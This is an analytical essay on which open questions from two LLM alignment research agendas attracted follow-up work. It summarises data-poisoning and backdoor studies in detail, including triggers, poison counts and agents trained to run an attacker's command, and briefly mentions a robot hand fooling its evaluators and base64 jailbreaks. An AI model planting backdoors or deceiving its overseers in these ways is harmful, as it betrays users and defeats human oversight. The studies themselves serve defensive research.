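# Why some listed questions about aligning language models drew no follow-up work

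## The two lists and what counts as follow-up work

Researchers in many fields publish lists of open problems and invite others to work on them. Two such papers deal with the alignment of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model is aligned, roughly, when it is trying to do what its developers intend. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023; "the RLHF catalogue") lists the problems of a single training method. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024; "the LLM-safety survey") covers language-model safety as a whole and poses more than 200 research questions.

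Some of these questions have since become busy research areas, while others seem to have drawn no direct study. Possible explanations include chance, loose wording, the lack of a way to measure success, restricted access to the most capable models, career incentives and changes of fashion. Testing any of these explanations requires first establishing what the questions in the two papers are and what counts as following one up.

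### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Companies that build chatbots start from a base model, which has learned to continue text from the web. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains that model toward outputs that people rate highly. By 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were using it on their main chatbots. RLHF has three steps, which developers usually repeat.

In the first step, feedback, the developer samples outputs from the model and asks human evaluators to judge them, usually by choosing the better of two. The records of these choices are the preference data. In the standard notation, a judgement is y = f(H, x, ε), where x is the example being judged, H is the human and ε is random noise. This notation unrealistically treats H as one person whose wishes fit one reward function. Real projects employ many evaluators, and Casper and colleagues cite agreement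 rates of only 63% to 77% from three well-known projects. In an appendix, they propose a fuller formulation in which many people judge in varying contexts and each sees only some rendering of the model's output.

In the second step the developer trains a reward model, a network that takes an output and returns a score. Training adjusts its parameters φ to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ ℓ(r(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ(φ)

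Here ℓ measures how badly the reward model's score r(xᵢ) fits the human judgement yᵢ, and λ is a regulariser, which keeps the fit from becoming too complex. The trained reward model then scores the next step's outputs in place of the human evaluators, because there are too many for people to score them all.

The third step is policy training. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model whose behaviour the developer is shaping, here the language model. The developer adjusts it to maximise the expected value of r(x) plus a second regulariser, over outputs x that the model generates. That regulariser usually penalises drift from the base model. Without the penalty, language models often end up producing nonsense, because the reward model imperfectly approximates the evaluators' judgements and heavy optimisation favours outputs that it mistakenly scores highly.

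This basic loop never compares an output with a known correct answer. The reward model learns from evaluators' approval, so a confident error scores as high as a correct answer if evaluators like both equally.

### The RLHF catalogue

Casper and colleagues list 23 problems, each labeled "tractable" or "fundamental". They group the problems by the step at which they arise, with a separate heading for those that come from training the reward model and the policy together.

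| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Policy | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Joint training of reward model and policy | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 13 | 10 | 23 |

A problem is labeled tractable if better methods could reasonably address it while the developer keeps using RLHF, and fundamental if fully solving it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF.

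Two entries about the limits of human evaluators illustrate the difference between tractable and fundamental problems. In one experiment, people watched flat renderings of a robotic hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object, which looked the same on screen as reaching for it. Casper and colleagues call this problem tractable because a developer can show evaluators what they were missing. In another experiment, evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Casper and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of judging hard tasks at all, which they consider a fundamental problem that extra information can't solve.

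The authors describe the distinction as soft, and in the appendix justifying each label they call five of the 23 cases marginal. They expect improved methods to ease many of the fundamental problems, so "fundamental" does not mean that research is pointless. Nor does the label rank problems by how long a study would take or what it would cost. A paper that fully solves a fundamental problem is, by definition, about something other than RLHF, so a reader who searches only the RLHF literature may never find it.

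The headings state problems, and many entries read more like explanations than invitations to do research. One of the fundamental entries concerns the trade-off between feedback that is rich and feedback that is easy to collect. Suppose evaluators always see actions of type A as worth 1. They see actions of type B as worth 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook the benefit in the other 60% and see them as worth 0. Pairwise comparisons will favour A, which wins 60% of the time, although B averages 4. The example is clear and correct, but the reader has to work out what a researcher should do next.

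The explicit open questions tend to appear in the middle of paragraphs. Under the problem of choosing good evaluators, Casper and colleagues remark that the instructions given to annotators are another arbitrary choice, and that no public research had studied their effects. Under malicious evaluators, they write that the feasibility of poisoning the preference data is unclear. They end the entry on evaluating reward models by saying that nobody knows which choices in policy training matter most for the accuracy of the evaluation. The entry on the cost of good data, which they label fundamental, ends with a sentence listing three open problems: defining data diversity, relating it to data efficiency, and finding ways to select diverse data. None of those three obviously requires giving up RLHF. A later chapter on remedies adds more questions, such as which type of feedback works best for learning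 human goals.

The catalogue contains 23 questions if each heading counts as one. Counting the individual questions in the prose would give a much higher number, and two careful readers would probably disagree on it.

### The LLM-safety survey

Anwar and colleagues made their questions much easier to find. They describe 18 challenges in three groups and end each challenge with a numbered list of questions that link back to the discussion. The numbering runs to 215 in the version that *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in September 2024. Their project page has 213 questions and seems to follow an earlier draft, since some of its section references are off by one.

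| Group | Challenges | Questions in the published version | Questions on the project page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | 7 | 68 | 67 |
| Development and deployment methods | 6 | 63 | 63 |
| Sociotechnical challenges | 5 | 84 | 83 |
| *of which governance* | *1* | *35* | *35* |
| All | 18 | 215 | 213 |

The first group covers how language models work and what they can do, such as how a model learns a new task from examples in its prompt. The second covers the tools for building and checking models, from filtering training data to defending against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The sociotechnical group covers values, misuse, trust, economic effects and governance.

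The two papers also have different audiences. Casper and colleagues wanted to build common knowledge among industry practitioners as well as identify research questions, and much of their paper covers what companies should disclose. Anwar and colleagues wrote mainly for junior researchers and newcomers to the area. They assume the knowledge of a first-year graduate student in machine learning or language processing, and they mean each question to be roughly the size of a dissertation problem. They were partly responding to a worry, common after the success of large models, that academics without huge computing budgets had nothing left to contribute. They designed their list for people looking for a research topic, so it ought to have produced follow-up work if any list did.

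About two-fifths of the questions (84 of 215) complicate that expectation because they belong to the sociotechnical challenges. Anwar and colleagues say these challenges call primarily for expertise outside AI, but their main intended audience is technical. They also say that much of the sociotechnical part is technical too and just as accessible, which is fair for a question about watermarking machine-written text. A first-year machine-learning student seems less likely to take on question 211, which is about who owns the data that a language model creates.

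Some questions may also lack a finished study only because too little time has passed. A doctoral student who picked a question when the journal version appeared had spent about two years on it by the autumn of 2026, and a dissertation often takes longer.

The numbered items also vary in how much they cover. Question 127 has two parts: which of three training stages is most vulnerable to poisoning, and what explains the differences between them. One experiment could answer the first part and leave the second open.

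### Follow-up work, uptake and untouched questions

A listed question is any question or problem that one of the two papers states as open, whether it is numbered, has its own heading or takes up only half a sentence.

Follow-up work is later public research that directly tests or answers a listed question, whether or not it cites the list. For example, a study follows up on the question about annotator instructions if it gives different instructions to two groups of evaluators and compares the resulting preference data or models. Printing the instructions in an appendix, or remarking in passing that they probably matter, is not enough. Partial answers and findings of no effect count.

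Uptake is follow-up work whose authors credit the list as a reason for doing it. This is the closest thing to evidence that a list changed what somebody worked on, but authors may credit a list because it supports a project they had already chosen, and others may take an idea from a list and forget where they read it.

A question is untouched when a documented search finds no direct study of it. Because a single overlooked paper is enough to overturn that label, anyone who uses it should report their search terms and the cutoff date of their search.

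Citation counts measure none of these things. In a review of earlier work near the end of the LLM-safety survey, Anwar and colleagues use part of a sentence to cite the RLHF catalogue as a survey of RLHF's limitations. That adds one to the catalogue's citations but answers none of its questions. Nor does it show that the catalogue had reached new readers, since the two papers share seven authors. Conversely, suppose that some psychologists who study questionnaires test how the wording of guidelines shifts people's ratings of chatbot answers, and publish in a psychology journal without referring to machine-learning agendas. Their work would answer at least part of one of the catalogue's questions without adding to its citation count. A citation also points to a whole paper, so a citation of the survey doesn't show which of its 215 questions, if any, the citing author had in mind.

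An audit of what came of each question on the two lists would help. A brief search turned up no published audit of either list, which is weak evidence that none exists. The survey's project page doesn't give a status or a link to later work for any question.

### Four states that look alike from outside

Even a careful search that finds no follow-up work leaves four possibilities open, each needing a different explanation. For example, weak career incentives might explain why nobody has studied a question, but not why a company that answered it two years ago did not publish the answer.

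A question counts as **never studied** if nobody has tried to answer it, or nobody has got far enough to have a result. Asking why researchers stayed away makes sense only for these questions.

A question can seem to have no follow-up work because the work was done under another name. Question 131 in the survey is how to detect backdoors in a trained model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted by an attacker, that appears only when the input contains some trigger. Anwar and colleagues note that the literature also calls this trojan detection, so a search for one term alone could miss work filed under the other. They give no such synonym for the question about annotator instructions. A searcher would have to guess at "annotation guidelines", "rater training" or "questionnaire design", and the relevant work might be in a field that has never used the word "alignment". In principle, more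 searching can fix this problem.

Some listed questions may have been studied privately. Casper and colleagues write that research and product teams already knew about many of RLHF's shortcomings, although little public work had set them out. A company that has collected preference data for years has very likely changed its instructions and may have compared the results. Outsiders cannot tell from the public literature whether a question was studied privately or never studied, and Casper and colleagues argue that following progress on their list requires some disclosure. Under the definitions above, a privately studied question is still untouched because follow-up work has to be public, but that does not mean nobody cared about it.

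A listed question can become obsolete for some developers while staying open for others. Anwar and colleagues expect developers to sidestep some of the challenges in their survey, or to solve them by accident while improving performance. Other challenges may change form until the survey's research directions are out of date. The catalogue's question about which choices in policy training most affect the evaluation of a reward model applies only if there is a separate reward model to evaluate. Some newer methods, including direct preference optimisation, which the survey mentions, train the language model on preference data directly. The question no longer applies to a developer who has switched entirely to such a method, so a lack of follow-up work from that developer is reasonable. For a developer who still trains a reward model, the question is as open as it was in 2023.

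## Five topics judged neglected in 2024 and what happened to them

Looking back over a long list, it is easy to pick the questions that suit a favourite explanation. A judgement made before anyone knew the outcome is harder to bend. In June 2024 David Krueger and Usman Anwar published a post about the LLM-safety survey on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers discuss their work. Anwar was the survey's first author and Krueger was his doctoral supervisor. They named several topics that they thought too few people were working on, and five of these make a small cohort to follow:

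- Data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data. They considered it as alarming as jailbreaking, yet "highly neglected".
- Training-data attribution, which traces a model's output back to particular training examples. They called it "neglected but likely quite impactful".
- Changing pretraining, the stage in which a base model learns from web text, so that later safety work goes better. They gave it the same verdict as attribution.
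- Removing undesirable capabilities that the developer doesn't know about, which they also called "highly neglected".
- Trade-offs between safety and performance, which they thought highly important but "only nominally popular within the AI Safety community".

The judgments of neglect were impressions, not based on counts of papers. The post also advertised the survey, so its two writers had some reason to play up the gaps. A topic that alignment researchers neglect may also be an active research area in computer security or statistics.

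### Data poisoning

The usual aim of poisoning is to plant a backdoor. Questions 126 to 131 of the survey cover this subject. In early 2024 nobody had shown that an attacker could compromise a language model through its pretraining data. Testing this properly meant pretraining a model, which Anwar and colleagues estimated would cost roughly $300,000 for one with 7 billion parameters. In question 126 they therefore ask for a cheaper fine-tuning experiment that could stand in for pretraining. In the accompanying discussion they also ask what percentage of the data an attacker would need, whether poison works better early or late in training, and whether one backdoor could unlock arbitrary harmful behaviour.

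Four months after the forum post, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models for *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* instead of using the substitute that needs less compute. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 0.1% were poison. They then gave the models ordinary chatbot training, starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates good example answers, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO).

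"Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs" tested four attacks. Three used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat the private text in its prompt, or comply with a harmful request. The fourth had no trigger and biased the model's comparisons of products or facts for every user. All but the harmful-compliance attack had a measurable effect after chatbot training. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts and persisted even when the poison made up only 0.001% of the pre-training data.

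Zhang and colleagues cite the survey for the claim that the danger of pretraining poisoning was an open question, so their paper counts as follow-up work. But it is weak evidence that the list changed anyone's plans. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr co-wrote both papers. The survey first appeared in April 2024 and the poisoning study in October. Six months is a short time to pretrain and test a series of models, so the team may well have started before the forum post, or even before the survey came out.

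A year later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on a larger study. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave each one 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made the model output gibberish, and 100 were not, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training tokens. The survey had asked what percentage of the training data an attacker needs to poison, but for this behaviour at least, the number of poisoned documents is a better measure.

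Souly and colleagues also ran nearly the experiment that question 126 asks for. Anwar and colleagues had suggested continuing the training of an open model whose intermediate versions are public. Souly's team resumed pretraining one such model, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Rando worked on both papers, but the later one doesn't cite Anwar and colleagues' survey, so it counts as follow-up work but not uptake.

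Souly and colleagues studied simple behaviours, gibberish and language switching, and did not test whether these would survive realistic chatbot training. They left both that question and more complex behaviours to future work, giving as one example backdoors in agents (models that act on a computer instead of only writing text). Hu, Hu and colleagues partly addressed both gaps in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% poison, then turned each into an agent using only clean data. The hidden behaviour was to run an attacker's command on the user's machine.

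With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest agent issued the command on 92.7% of test prompts, the middle-sized one on 51.9%, and the smallest on 13.1%. With the other trigger, the largest agent reached only 10.5%. These figures count a prompt as a success for the attacker if any of 32 attempts works. That is reasonable for an agent that will encounter the trigger many times, but a single attempt would succeed less often. On standard capability tests, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and a clean model of the same size 58.3%, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

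These results also bear on question 128, which is partly about how a model's size affects its vulnerability. Larger models were no safer in either study. Hu and colleagues trained every size on the same 100 billion tokens, which isolates the effect of size, while Souly and colleagues, in their main comparison, gave larger models more data, as developers do in practice. Question 128 also covers whether narrow and general backdoors behave differently, but there is much less evidence on this. The harmful-compliance attack in the 2024 study was an attempt at a general backdoor, and it faded during chatbot training.

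Question 129 is whether an attacker can poison a model with text that describes a behaviour but gives no examples of it. Hu and colleagues found that this works, and that it worked better than examples in most of their settings. They credit the idea to earlier research on fine-tuning with synthetic documents.

By mid-2025 the subject had enough papers for its own survey. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found four papers on just one type of attack during instruction tuning. The topic is no longer "highly neglected", but most of the work has gone into measuring attacks. Question 126 also asks for defences, and none of the three pretraining studies has one among its main results.

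### Which training stage is most vulnerable to poisoning?

Question 127 compares data poisoning during pretraining, instruction tuning (SFT on instructions) and RLHF. It may be the question a security team would most like answered, since they would then know which data to guard first. Before the survey, Rando and Tramèr had found that RLHF was considerably harder to poison than instruction tuning, but that a backdoor planted during RLHF could be more general.

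Two later studies compare some of the stages. One is *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that Krueger co-wrote. It tests attacks that poison either the SFT data or the preference data to make models insert chosen content into their answers. Poisoning the SFT data was generally more effective. For one model, Phi-2, attack success was 3.59% with poisoned preference data and 86.40% with poisoned SFT data.

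Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, followed poison through the later stages of training. They used models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and their backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. These are their results for the smallest model after SFT and then DPO:

| Poisoned share of SFT refusal examples | Poisoned share of DPO preference pairs | Harmful compliance when the trigger is present |
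|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

DPO looks like the weak point here, whereas SFT looked like the weak point in *PoisonBench*. The two teams planted different behaviours, which may account for some of the disagreement. The result also depends on when the model is tested, since SFT can look very vulnerable before preference training but not afterwards. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 2% of the refusal examples, the success rate was above 90% straight after SFT and close to zero after clean preference training.

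The team also tried the older form of RLHF, which uses a separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's preference data had almost no effect by itself. Combined with poisoned SFT data, it produced a working backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest. If attacks on separate stages can reinforce each other like this, ranking the stages individually misses part of the danger.

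The percentages in the table are also hard to compare. The SFT data had 4,500 refusal examples, so 0.5% is only about 22 examples, while the DPO percentage is a share of a different dataset. Sanderson and colleagues add the two percentages and call the sum a fixed budget, but equal percentages of two datasets don't necessarily take an attacker the same amount of work.

Neither comparison includes pretraining. Sanderson and colleagues leave its interaction with the later stages to future work. Hu and colleagues trained models through every stage but poisoned only the pretraining data. Souly and colleagues poisoned both pretraining and fine-tuning data, and used language switching in both, but they used different models for the two stages and did not rank them. A search up to October 2026 found no experiment that poisons each of the three stages in turn, with the same model and target behaviour,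 and compares the finished models.

Such an experiment looks feasible at small scale. A team could plant the same number of poisoned examples in one stage at a time, finish the training normally, and test every model at the end. All the runs that poison a later stage could start from the same clean pretrained model. Defining "most vulnerable" is harder. Anwar and colleagues mention both how little poison an attack needs and how feasible it is in the real world, and the most vulnerable stage can differ between these two measures. Anybody can put text on the web, while companies usually curate the data for later stages. Pretraining could therefore need more poisoned documents than SFT and still be the easier target.

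The second part of question 127, about what explains the differences between stages, is further from an answer. Sanderson and colleagues describe their work as empirical and call for more theory. The kind of behaviour planted may matter. The backdoors that faded under clean training, in their study and in the one by Zhang and colleagues, both made models comply with harmful requests, which safety training directly discourages. The backdoors that survived produced gibberish after a strange trigger, or a particular computer command, and safety training contains little that would discourage either. This is a guess from a few experiments, and testing it would mean planting several behaviours in the same model.

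Question 127 is therefore partly answered, after more than two years of active research on closely related topics. The sequential-poisoning study addresses it most directly, but shows no visible sign of the list's influence. None of the five people who wrote the study worked on the survey, and they don't cite it.

### Training-data attribution

Much less is known about what became of the other four topics, because only the poisoning questions have had the documented search for follow-up work that is needed before calling a question untouched. The survey's questions on those four topics are clear enough, however, and some of the poisoning results are relevant to them.

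Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice and its developer wants to know which training documents are to blame. The direct method is to remove a document, retrain the model and see what changes, which is hopeless for a collection of billions. Influence functions estimate the effect from the finished model instead. Giving a document z slightly more weight in training changes the model's loss on an output t at the rate

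−∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Each gradient ∇L measures how that loss responds to small changes in the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, with a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so every practical method has to approximate it.

Question 73 in the survey is how to scale attribution methods further, especially those that use influence functions, and how to use their results to improve pretraining data. Anwar and colleagues said that existing methods often miss relevant examples, and that methods with the same goal approximate it in different ways. They knew of no theoretically grounded method for reinforcement learning. It was also unclear how to treat a model trained in several stages, each with its own loss.

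The two requests in question 73 require different evidence. A faster or more accurate estimator would meet the request about scaling. Meeting the request about data requires using attribution to change a dataset, training a new model on it and showing that the new model behaves better. It also requires addressing Anwar and colleagues' question of whether filtering choices based on a small model help a large one. Attribution could easily become a busy field while few people train and test new models this way, which is expensive.

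The survey also discusses the subject in separate places, suggesting influence functions for studying how models learn to reason and attribution for detecting memorised answers. Someone auditing question 73 would have to search the literature on both. The poisoning experiments could also help test attribution methods, because the researchers know exactly which documents they planted. A method that cannot find the 250 documents behind an obvious backdoor is unlikely to find the causes of something subtler.

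### Changing pretraining to help safety

Most safety work starts after pretraining, when the model has already absorbed a lot of harmful material. Questions 74 to 76 are about what developers could do earlier. Question 74 concerns pretraining with human feedback, in which each passage is labelled good or bad. The model learns from both kinds, and the developer then prompts it with the "good" label. Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether the labels were needed throughout pretraining or only on a fraction of the documents. Question 75 is about making models easier to interpret.

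Question 76 is about task-blocking models, which are meant to be highly resistant to learning or performing specific harmful tasks. Krueger and Anwar say the aim is to make it hard for an adversary to fine-tune a model until it shows a harmful capability. This standard is demanding because a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still contain the knowledge to build one, and a short round of fine-tuning can undo the refusal. Even a model that never learned the material might pick it up quickly. A study answers the question directly only if it has someone try to teach the model the blocked task and measures how much data or computing that takes.

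Leaving dangerous text out of the pretraining data is perhaps the simplest version of the idea. The 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance* is about this kind of filtering, so question 76 has at least one candidate for direct follow-up. The paper may also count toward question 65, listed in the survey under safety-performance trade-offs, which is about building models that excel in some areas while staying ignorant of dangerous ones. Anwar and colleagues were wary of filtering as practised in 2024 because it missed text whose harm depends on context and removed a disproportionate amount of writing by and about marginalised groups.

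The poisoning studies offer some indirect evidence that a safeguard learned in pretraining might survive later training. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the largest agent's backdoor had a success rate of 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. But nobody in that experiment was trying to remove the backdoor. A task-blocking model would face an opponent who knows what the safeguard is and trains against it.

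### Removing unknown undesirable capabilities

Question 84 is about removing bad behaviours that developers haven't noticed and so can't target in training. The survey's example is GPT-4's ability to read text in base64, an encoding that turns ordinary writing into strings of letters and digits. This ability seemed harmless until people used it to get forbidden requests past the model's safeguards. A smaller, compressed version of GPT-4 was much worse at reading ciphers, so Anwar and colleagues wondered whether compression might remove obscure abilities in general. They asked the same about distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an old one.

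A backdoor is a good test case because researchers know it is there and can check whether training removes it without using that knowledge. The survey said no techniques existed for removing such hidden capabilities. The poisoning studies have since tested ordinary clean training, with varying results. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Clean training barely changed the agents' backdoor.

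Sanderson and colleagues argue that preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it, but their main comparison doesn't quite show this. After poisoned SFT, the backdoor stopped working in runs with clean preference training and worked in runs with poisoned preference training. No model in that comparison lost the behaviour and then regained it. A further run comes closer to testing the claim. They poisoned the SFT data, ran clean DPO, and only then introduced a poisoned reward model, and the backdoor did not return. Clean DPO may have removed it or suppressed it too thoroughly for that attack to revive.

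A convincing answer to question 84 would need to show that a capability no longer appears even after serious attempts to bring it back. The main experiments in these papers test further training rather than compression and distillation, the subject of question 84. The papers are useful related work, but counting them as answers in an audit would be too generous.

### Safety-performance trade-offs

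Making a model safer can make it less useful. In his slides, Krueger had used a paperweight as an example of an "AI system" that maximises safety. Questions 63 to 68 of the survey cover how to measure safety and usefulness, along which dimensions they conflict, how the conflict varies with the setting, and whether better methods could remove it. Anwar and colleagues were especially interested in trade-offs that give developers a strong reason to sacrifice safety.

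A commenter on the forum post preferred the term to the older "alignment tax" but worried that it would still mislead people in governance, most of whom would never read the caveats. The commenter wanted a phrase that made clear that the trade-off was between performance and a lower bound on risk. Krueger found the point interesting but still thought the term was acceptable.

Follow-up on this topic is unusually hard to recognise. Researchers who propose a safety method often report a capability score as well, to show that the method did no damage. The two scores together give some information about the trade-off between safety and capability, even though the researchers were not studying it. The topic could look crowded or nearly empty, depending on whether an auditor counts these incidental scores as follow-up. A direct answer to question 66 would apply a safety method at several strengths,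 plot the performance lost at each one, and repeat this for different kinds of safety. Question 68 is about causes, so answering it would take more than these measurements.

### What sets poisoning apart

Poisoning is the only one of the five topics whose growth is well documented, and it had several advantages. Experiments are easy to score, since a triggered model either shows the planted behaviour or doesn't. Small models gave interesting results. The findings were also alarming, unlike a better estimate of H⁻¹.

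Several researchers also stayed with the topic. Rando and Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, worked on all three pretraining studies, and Yiming Zhang, first author of the 2024 paper, advised the 2026 one. Each study addressed something the previous one had left open. Souly and colleagues named agents and persistence as gaps, and a team that included two of them reported on both a year later. The open questions in their own previous papers probably influenced these researchers more than a list of 215 questions did.

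Any of these advantages might explain the activity, but we can't tell which from these five cases, because the only topic with a documented record has all of them. A long enough list of possible explanations will also include one that matches by chance. If each of five topics has a one-half chance of having some feature, there is a 1 in 32 chance that the feature will exactly match a given division into busy and quiet topics. The division here is also uncertain, because a proper search might show that the other four topics were busy too.

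These five topics also lack a comparison group. Krueger and Anwar chose them because they looked neglected, and if research on language-model safety grew everywhere, some would have drawn new work without any special cause. A fairer test would also follow topics they considered popular, such as jailbreaking, and count direct studies of individual questions in both groups.

| Topic and survey questions | Follow-up | Unanswered or still to be checked |
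|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (126–131) | Zhang and colleagues, Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues on pretraining; *PoisonBench* and Sanderson and colleagues on later stages | Unanswered: which of the three stages is most vulnerable, and why |
| Training-data attribution (73) | No question-level search yet; poisoned models could serve as tests | To check: whether anyone has used attribution to improve pretraining data and obtained a better-behaved model |
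| Changing pretraining (74–76) | *Deep Ignorance* on filtering is a candidate; poisoning studies give indirect evidence that pretraining effects can last | To check: how well blocked tasks stay blocked when someone deliberately trains the model on them |
| Removing unknown capabilities (84) | Indirect evidence from backdoors under clean training | To check: whether compression or distillation removes capabilities that nobody has identified |
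| Safety-performance trade-offs (63–68) | No question-level search yet; incidental capability scores are easy to mistake for follow-up | To check: which trade-offs are severe, and whether better methods can remove them |

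## How many questions would go untouched by chance

Even if researchers had no reason to avoid any question in the LLM-safety survey, some questions would draw no papers, because the survey lists more than 200 and researchers mostly choose their topics independently. The neglect needs a special explanation only if more questions went untouched than we would expect by chance.

### Spreading papers over 213 questions

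Take the 213 questions on the survey's project page and imagine that N papers each address one question, picked at random. All the paper counts in this calculation are hypothetical. A single paper misses a given question with probability 212/213, and all N papers miss it with probability (212/213)^N, which is very close to e^(−N/213). The expected number of untouched questions is therefore about

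213 × e^(−N/213)

With 213 papers, one per question on average, about 78 questions get none. With 426 papers, about 29 still get none, though the number would usually fall between 21 and 37. The expected number drops to one at about 1,140 papers, more than five per question.

Real papers spread less evenly, partly because fashions and the technology change. If a fifth of the questions (43) received 80% of the 426 papers, they would average about eight papers each, and almost certainly none would go untouched. The other 170 questions would share 85 papers, an average of half a paper each, and about 170 × e^(−0.5) = 103 would get none.

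The same 426 papers now leave 103 questions untouched instead of 29. The difference comes from the unequal split between the groups, which needs explaining. But every question in the unpopular group had the same 61% chance of drawing no papers, so in this example only luck separates the about 67 that got a paper from the 103 that didn't.

Even a very unequal distribution doesn't prove that the questions differ. Suppose all 213 start out equal, but papers attract more papers, so that a question with k papers is k + 1 times as likely to get the next one as a question with none. After 426 papers, about 71 questions are still untouched, and the fifth with the most papers have about 60% of the total, compared with about 41% if papers were spread at random. Work on data poisoning grew partly this way, with each pretraining study addressing gaps the previous one had left.

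| How the papers fall | Hypothetical papers | Questions expected to stay untouched |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 213 | 78 |
| At random | 426 | 29 |
| Papers attract more papers | 426 | 71 |
| 80% go to 43 questions | 426 | 103 |

The calculation assumes that each paper addresses exactly one question. In practice, one paper can address several, as the study of poisoned agents by Hu and colleagues did, and this would lower the number of questions left untouched. Broad questions are also more likely to be addressed than narrow ones, which would usually raise that number.

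Comparing one question that drew a study with one that didn't can give a false explanation for neglect. If someone picks two of the 170 unpopular questions at random, there is a 48% chance that exactly one of them has a paper. If that one is precisely worded and the other is vague, vagueness will look like the cause. Comparing many questions is more informative. With 85 vague and 85 precise questions from this group, a difference of about 15 percentage points in the share left untouched would be hard to attribute to chance.

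Chance is less likely to explain a gap in a crowded research area. A question in the popular group has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of drawing no papers. Question 127 is still only partly answered despite all the research on data poisoning, so it is more likely to need a special explanation than an untouched question on a quiet topic.

### Measured follow-up in medicine and conservation

Medical researchers have measured what happens after somebody calls for a study. Many of their figures concern Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews, which gather and assess the existing studies of a treatment. Clarke, Clarke and Clarke read the "implications for research" section of all 2,535 reviews in one 2005 issue of the Cochrane Library for *How useful are Cochrane reviews in identifying research needs?* (2007). Only 3.2% of the reviews explicitly ruled out further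 research as unnecessary or unfeasible, and 82% suggested specific treatments to evaluate. About 21% mentioned a relevant study that was already planned or under way, which can't have been a response to that review.

*Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* comes nearest to measuring follow-up work regardless of whether anyone credited the review. It sampled 682 Cochrane reviews from 2010, of which 293 had an update by June 2017. Of these updates, 204 included a meta-analysis (a pooled statistical result) for the main outcome. Sixty of the 204 (29%) added new trials to that analysis, another 17 added trials that were not in English, and 111 added none.

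Over half of these updates gained no new trial on their main outcome in up to seven years. The share of all 682 reviews with a new trial to add could be even lower, since reviewers have more reason to update when they know of new trials. But the other 389 reviews had no update, so these figures don't show whether their questions drew new trials.

Bunn, Trivedi and colleagues (2014), in *The impact of Cochrane Systematic Reviews*, came closer to measuring uptake. In 2013 they checked 60 reviews published or updated between 2007 and 2011 for signs of influence. Researchers had cited 13 of the 60 (22%) in the protocol or background section of a new study. The rate for typical reviews is probably lower, because Bunn and colleagues picked 40 of the 60 for their likely impact. Most of the follow-on studies they identified were the reviewers' own work, much as members of the survey's team went on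 to study data poisoning. The reviews look more influential by citation count, with 27 of the 60 having at least 100 citations on Google Scholar.

Researchers can also answer a review's question without using the review. In *Unknown knowns*, Cooper, Jones and Sutton started with Cochrane reviews from 1996 and contacted the researchers behind trials that reviewers added in 2002 or 2003. Of the 24 who replied, 11 had known about the relevant review when they designed their trial, and it had influenced only two of them. Counting only acknowledged influence would have missed 22 of these 24 follow-up trials.

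In *Empty Reviews*, Yaffe, Montgomery and colleagues (2012) counted 376 Cochrane reviews with no included studies in August 2010, or 8.7% of the active ones. An empty review is close to a record of an untouched question, although its reviewers may have found studies that didn't meet their standards.

The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative, resembles the survey more closely because it exists to produce lists. It brings together patients, carers and clinicians to agree on the ten most important research questions about a condition. In *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, Tatum analysed 525 of these priorities for a student dissertation and found that 17% had led to funded research, either under way or complete. The figure was 45% when steps such as a funded brief for doctoral research were also counted.

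Tatum's summary gives no follow-up period, which makes the 17% hard to interpret. The dissertation's coding seems to come from the project behind *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*, a synthesis of 515 priorities from 2016 to 2020. If Tatum's priorities date from about the same years, some may have had little time to attract funding.

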